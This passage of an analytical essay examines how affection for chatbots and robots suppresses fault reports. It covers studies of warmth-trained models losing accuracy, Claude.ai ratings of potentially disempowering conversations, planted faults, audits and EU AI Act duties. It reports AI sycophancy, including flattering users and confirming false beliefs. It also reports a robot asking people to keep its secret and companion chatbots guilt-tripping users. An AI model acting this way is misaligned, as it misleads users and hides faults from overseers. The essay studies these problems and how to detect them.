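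These results are consistent if users dislike criticism, enjoy moderate agreement, and object to flattery they recognise. In that case, β would be positive for a rather blunt chatbot and might fall to zero or below for a fawning one. A developer guided by ratings would probably notice if its chatbot became as fawning as OpenAI's did in April 2025, but would have less reason to correct one that agreed with people slightly too often.

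### Does training for warmth cause errors?

A warmer chatbot would do little harm if it were just as accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether added warmth affects accuracy in five language models, including GPT-4o. They rewrote answers from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. They then asked the original and warmer models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

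The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London was the capital of France.

Messages in which users expressed closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap, which suggests that a fond message doesn't by itself make a warm model less accurate. This is a little reassuring about attached users, but those who turn to a chatbot when they are sad would still face the larger gap.

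The extra errors seem to come from the warmth, not the additional training. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the models similar training with answers rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. So a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

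However, the rewritten answers contained "validating language" as well as empathy and informal wording. Some of the increased agreement with false beliefs may come from teaching the models to validate people rather than from making them friendly. A developer might be able to train a friendly model that still tells users when they are wrong. The models in the experiment also date from 2024, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined, but not disappeared, over successive generations of its models.

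If warmth does reduce accuracy, a developer that selects for warmth will lower quality without intending to. The invented example of five updates used an assumed loss of 0.2 points of quality for each point of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues' results do not give a figure on that scale, but they make it reasonable to assume some loss.

### Ratings and attachment on Claude.ai

Experiments can vary an AI's behaviour but usually last only a few minutes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic.

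The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, decide for a user whether they are a good person, or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could see that harm was possible but usually couldn't see whether it happened.

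An AI model first filtered out conversations where such distortion was unlikely, like requests for help with code, which left 110,233 of the 1.5 million. A more capable model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for four other features, including attachment. Of the kinds of distortion, severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe attachment, which included users saying things like "I don't know who I am without you", appeared in about 1 in 1,200.

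Sharma and colleagues checked the automated ratings against a person's judgments of 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 judgments in total. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second measure is lenient on a four-level scale, since a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that was not severe. Fifty conversations are also too few to check the rates of very rare events. If the model wrongly rated attachment as severe in 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations, more than half of the apparent severe cases would be mistakes.

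Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, values and actions. It was also true across topics, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships than for conversations about code don't fully explain the difference.

When there were signs that a distortion had really happened, the ratings depended on the kind of distortion. The share of thumbs-up fell below average when users seemed to have adopted distorted values or acted on the AI's scripts. Some had sent messages the AI had written and then said things like "it wasn't me". The share stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who regret a message know that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot for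 revealing it.

The contrast is plausible, but the method exaggerates it. Sharma and colleagues often identified distorted values and actions by expressions of regret, and users who express regret are likely to give low ratings. They identified distorted beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them, and those users are likely to give high ratings. The result for values is particularly weak because they could find no confirmed examples to test the values classifier on.

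Users may also rate a response before they know its consequences. Someone who likes a draft message may press thumbs-up, send it, and lose a friend over it the next day. Unless the user returns to the conversation and says so, the company's record will contain only the thumbs-up.

### Why the study does not isolate affection

Attached users were more likely to have conversations with potential for distortion, and such conversations received higher ratings. But Sharma and colleagues did not report ratings by level of attachment in their main analysis or appendices, so the study does not show whether attachment made people overlook the distortion.

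Distorting conversations could get higher approval than others even if nobody rated them higher for being distorting. Suppose attached users give a thumbs-up to 95 per cent of all their conversations, good or bad, and other users give one to 80 per cent. If attached users have 30 per cent of the distorting conversations but only 2 per cent of the rest, the distorting ones will get 84.5 per cent approval and the rest 80.3 per cent. Equally, attachment might have no effect on ratings, and everyone might simply enjoy being agreed with.

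The comparison seems feasible. If severe attachment were as common in the 563,612 rated conversations as in the general ones, the rated set would contain about 470 cases. That would be enough to estimate these users' approval rate to within about four percentage points, but there might be too few cases that also involve distortion to study the two together.

A high rating can also be justified. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a tired user with a report to finish, who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat, while another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers class the first as supporting disempowerment, but many people would find it more helpful and would have no reason to regret following it.

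That example comes from a further test of whether training would reinforce such answers. The researchers had Claude invent 3,600 conversations that could lead to a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude then wrote up to 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best. Letting it choose from more answers did not greatly change the share of disempowering ones. So the preference for distorting conversations in the raw ratings did not clearly carry over into this part of training, but the training did not remove the problem either.

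### What ratings are good at

Ratings help to find faults that users can recognise. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user whose chatbot forgets the question, gives code that crashes or refuses a harmless request notices at once and has little reason to be polite. Companies also cannot anticipate every fault. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy, but feedback from real use helped the company recognise the problem within three days.

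Users read more conversations than any team of auditors could. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, an audit of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce the fault 10,000 times. Even if only one affected user in a hundred pressed thumbs-down, the company would receive 100 reports a day, though somebody would still have to find them among the other complaints.

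This advantage depends on users disliking the fault. If nobody minds it, 10,000 cases a day may produce no thumbs-down ratings. A low number of complaints is therefore good evidence that a chatbot rarely crashes, but poor evidence that it rarely flatters people or confirms their delusions.

The value of a thumbs-up as evidence of safety also depends on the kind of error the system makes. Suppose 10 per cent of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If users give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of the correct answers but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, an answer with a thumbs-up has a 3.6 per cent chance of being wrong, so the rating is useful evidence. But if the wrong answers are flattering, users might give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the correct answers and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. An answer with a thumbs-up would then have a 10.6 per cent chance of being wrong, slightly higher than the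 original 10 per cent.

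## How to measure and correct for missing fault reports

To find out how many faults its users leave unreported, a company needs a set of faults that it can count without relying on those users. It can plant the faults itself, record them automatically, or send someone to look for them.

### Planting faults

Suppose a manufacturer makes some of its robot vacuums skip a patch of floor now and then, keeps a list of the skipped patches, and counts how many of them owners report. If owners report planted faults as readily as real ones, then:

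**actual faults = reports of real faults ÷ share of planted faults that users report**

The table applies this to two invented groups, each with its own model of vacuum. The groups are the same size and use their machines equally.

| | Fond users | Neutral users |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 200 | 200 |
| Planted faults that users report | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Reports of real faults | 45 | 60 |
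| Estimated real faults | 45 ÷ 0.15 = 300 | 60 ÷ 0.30 = 200 |

The vacuum whose users are fond of it gets fewer complaints but has 50% more faults than the other model, so a manufacturer that set its priorities by complaints would repair the less faulty model first.

The estimate is rough, because all these counts vary by chance. With 200 planted faults in each group, the fond users' machines could plausibly have from 0.9 to 2.5 times as many faults as the others. Planting 1,000 in each group would narrow the range to 1.0 to 2.2. Planting still more would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of real reports.

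Airports use a similar method to check the people who screen bags. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to 1 to 4 per cent of the bags on the screen. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added the item. If the system did not add the item, staff inspect the bag further. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the US aviation authority planned to collect every screener's responses every three months and use them to judge security teams.

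Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a score good enough for a first impression, as long as the images were not too easy. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed more images. Vacuum owners would not tolerate 100 planted faults each, so a manufacturer could use planted faults to compare groups of owners but not individuals.

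Buser and colleagues also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items, which is good evidence that planted images measure a real skill. But the screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images.

### When planted faults mislead

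Planted items may be easier to find than real ones because some look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and their ratings suggest that about a third of such images contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of the images of bags.

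If planted faults are easier to report than real ones, the formula underestimates the number of real faults. A comparison between groups can still be valid. If both groups of vacuum owners reported real faults at half the rate of planted ones, the true totals would be 600 and 400, and the fond users' model would still have more faults.

The comparison fails if the error differs between the groups. Planted faults have to be harmless, and fondness may suppress reports most when a fault is trivial. Suppose fond users ignore most skipped patches but report the vacuum falling downstairs as readily as anyone else, and so report 15 per cent of planted faults and 30 per cent of real ones. Their 45 reports would then represent only 150 real faults, and their vacuum would be the better of the two. A manufacturer could check for this by planting faults that range from barely visible to quite annoying.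 If the gap in reporting between fond and neutral users shrinks as the faults get worse, the simple formula overstates the faults of the machine that people like relative to the other machine's.

Planting faults also changes how people behave. Airports plant fake threats partly to keep screeners alert, since people are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. An owner who knows that some faults are planted may watch the vacuum more closely, or may dismiss a real fall as another test. Keeping the tests secret would avoid this but would mean experimenting on customers without their consent. A compromise is to ask for general consent in advance without saying when the faults will occur.

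A screener also has a button within reach and a duty to press it, whereas an owner has to find a complaint form and decide to fill it in. Planting faults in a vacuum cleaner would measure all four reporting steps only if owners had to use the ordinary complaint process.

With a chatbot, planting a fault means telling a user something false. A wrong release date for a film does little harm if the chatbot corrects it a few minutes later, but a wrong dose of medicine could kill someone. Flattery is easier to plant safely. Researchers could give volunteers someone else's weak business plan, have the chatbot call it brilliant, and count how many volunteers object, both among those who are attached to the chatbot and among those who aren't.

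### Audits and logs

An audit looks for real faults, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audited hospitals this way. It had already identified cases in which hospital care harmed patients in October 2018. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, it asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained those cases.

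Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49 per cent of 266 harmful events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and that it was unclear whether another 16 per cent were there. The hospitals had therefore recorded between 35 and 51 per cent. Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missing events to be harm, so much of the loss occurred when people judged whether an event was worth reporting. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found a further loss after events were recorded, as hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded events they were required to report to outside authorities.

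There is no reason to think fondness for a machine caused these losses. An audit that finds half of a robot's faults missing from the complaints file would therefore not show that affection was the cause. The auditor would have to compare fond and neutral users to show that.

TechTarget reports that hospitals missed 86 per cent of harmful events in a 2012 audit, so they seem to have improved. But audits are slow, and the hospitals answered questions in 2023 about patients from 2018. Many chatbots would have been replaced twice in those five years.

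Logs are a faster way to find missing reports. When a robot vacuum's defective stair sensor misses an edge, a motion sensor can still record the fall. The manufacturer can then check how many logged falls have a matching complaint, and compare owners who have named their robot with owners who have not. A chatbot's log is harder to use because it contains every false answer but does not mark which ones are false, so somebody has to read the conversations or train another AI system to do it.

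Two incomplete lists of faults can also be used to estimate how many faults are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. If users report 60 faults, an independent audit finds 50, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200. The users reported 15 of the auditors' 50 faults, or 30 per cent, so they probably reported about 30 per cent of all faults.

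This works only if being on one list doesn't make a fault more likely to be on the other. But both lists tend to include the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there are 100 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones, and that users and auditors each find half of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones. Each list will have about 60 faults, with about 26 on both, so the formula will give 138 instead of 200. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* notes that few studies had compared such estimates with the number of defects that actually remained.

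### Remedies at each reporting step

Automatic logging records a robot vacuum's fall whether or not the owner sees it or is fond of the machine. The owner does not have to notice or report the faults that logging can detect. None of the studies of fondness described so far compared logs with complaints, so it is unclear how many of the reports lost to affection logging would recover. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A vacuum's log can show when a household is out, and a companion chatbot's log may contain things the user has told nobody else. A company could count falls without storing a map of the home, but an engineer could not learn from the count alone why the robot fell.

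Changing overseers regularly may also help, because a newcomer can recognize a fault that the last operator had come to see as a quirk. Airports already limit how long a screener looks at X-ray images, but they do this to prevent a decline in performance. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU allows only 20 minutes at a time, even though little is known about how performance changes over that period.

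Rotation could make matters worse. In Merritt's X-ray experiments, how much people liked the system predicted how much they relied on it mainly near the start, so a team that kept changing overseers might always have someone relying on a first impression. The team would also lose detailed knowledge, such as the bomb-disposal operator's feel for a robot's loose controls. Asking departing operators to write down the machine's quirks would preserve some of that knowledge, and the list would serve as a fault report.

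An outside reviewer is less likely than the operator to be fond of the machine or to feel that its failure reflects badly on them. The hospital audit shows that outsiders can find problems missing from an organisation's own records, but it does not show that they judge the cause more fairly. Reviewers cost money, and with chatbots they may have to read private conversations. They also know less than the operator and may mistake a sensible workaround for a fault. It may be best for the operator to describe what happened and the reviewer to decide what caused it. Somebody then has to act on the reviewer's opinion. OpenAI failed to act on its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

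A company can ask "Did you like it?" and "Did it fail?" as separate questions. The laundry-robot experiments support separating them, because people could lose trust in the robot without liking it less. General questions also miss faults, as they did in the interviews about the faulty NAO robot. But none of these studies tested whether separate questions produce more fault reports.

The question about failure should name particular events, such as falling, getting stuck or ignoring an instruction, because people disagree about what counts as a failure. HHS OIG similarly blamed narrow definitions for many of the missing records in hospitals and recommended a common classification of harm. However, naming events makes the form longer, and fewer people finish a long form. Better questions also won't reveal flattering answers that the user sincerely believes.

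Having a person or a separate form ask for feedback, instead of the machine, is easy. The evidence that it matters is mixed, since the politeness effect disappeared in the larger experiment with desktop computers. Letting the machine ask also has an advantage, because it can do so right after a failure, when the user still remembers the details. Owners like those of Spot have a different reason not to report faults, since they may lose their robot if they do. Promising to repair and return the same machine would address that directly, though it may cost more than sending a replacement. None of the studies above tested such a promise.

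A company can also ask for another rating once the user has seen the results of the chatbot's advice. The Claude.ai ratings offer weak support for this, because approval was lower where users had come to regret acting on an answer. To follow up, the company must keep a link between a person and a conversation for weeks, which rules out fully anonymous ratings. Users who have stopped using the product may not reply, and those who still believe a false answer will probably approve of it again.

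### Whether to make machines less endearing

All these remedies leave people's fondness for machines unchanged. A manufacturer could instead reduce it by building machines that have no face or name and don't make small talk.

The main argument against this is that people may not use a machine they dislike, even when it would help them, much as some paper-mill operators rejected useful controllers. Warmth may also make people cooperate with a machine, which could be one reason families cleared the floor for a Roomba.

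A manufacturer can also receive fewer reports about an unpopular machine because fewer people keep using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people keep using a charming robot and 400 keep using a plain one, and that each person's robot has one fault. If the charming robot's users report 15 per cent of faults and the plain robot's users report 30 per cent, the manufacturer gets 150 reports about the first and 120 about the second. The manufacturer has more chances to learn that the charming robot has a fault, but 850 of the faults in charming robots go unreported, compared with 280 in plain ones.

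The best evidence for making machines less sociable is that visitors kept Robovie's secret far more often when the robot was highly social than when it was rudimentary. The evidence from chatbots is less clear. Training models to be warm made them less accurate, but attached users complained loudly about outages and changes, and users of a colder product might not have done so.

Designers could remove the behaviors that make criticism harder and still give a machine a pleasant voice. These behaviors include Robovie's request for secrecy, BERT2's question about whether it had got the job, and messages that make users feel guilty about leaving a companion chatbot. Judging by the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users may be a bigger problem than its friendliness. A friendly machine might even collect more reports if it thanked people for pointing out its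 mistakes, but none of these experiments tested that.

The right amount of personality also depends on the system's job. A companion chatbot needs warmth to serve its purpose, but a program that helps an official decide who receives a benefit needs little personality.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. The duties most relevant to fault reporting apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products.

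*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

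Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also inform the provider immediately of any serious incident and keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

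None of these articles mentions affection. The warning about automation bias covers part of the problem, since an overseer who likes a system may check it less. It does not cover an overseer who corrects an error but doesn't report it, to protect the system, because that person has not relied on the system too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A charming interface could be one such cause.

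The time limits in Article 73 also start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident. If an overseer blames a failure on their own mistake and tells nobody, the provider may never learn of it. Overseers who are fond of a machine are most likely to leave small faults unreported, and the article doesn't cover these unless they lead to serious harm.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on classification, human oversight and deployers. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. For AI in machinery, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to a separate regulation by August 2028.

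Sources disagree about when incident reporting begins. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. They probably differ because the Omnibus left the article's date unchanged but delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty has little practical effect until those rules apply.

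The neighbour with the shoebox would have no duty to report in any case. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that deployers' duties do not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

Article 72 is the provision closest to the remedies above. It requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources. A provider that only waited for complaints would struggle to meet that standard, but the article does not require an estimate of how many faults go unreported. The Commission must publish guidance on these monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could recommend such an estimate there.
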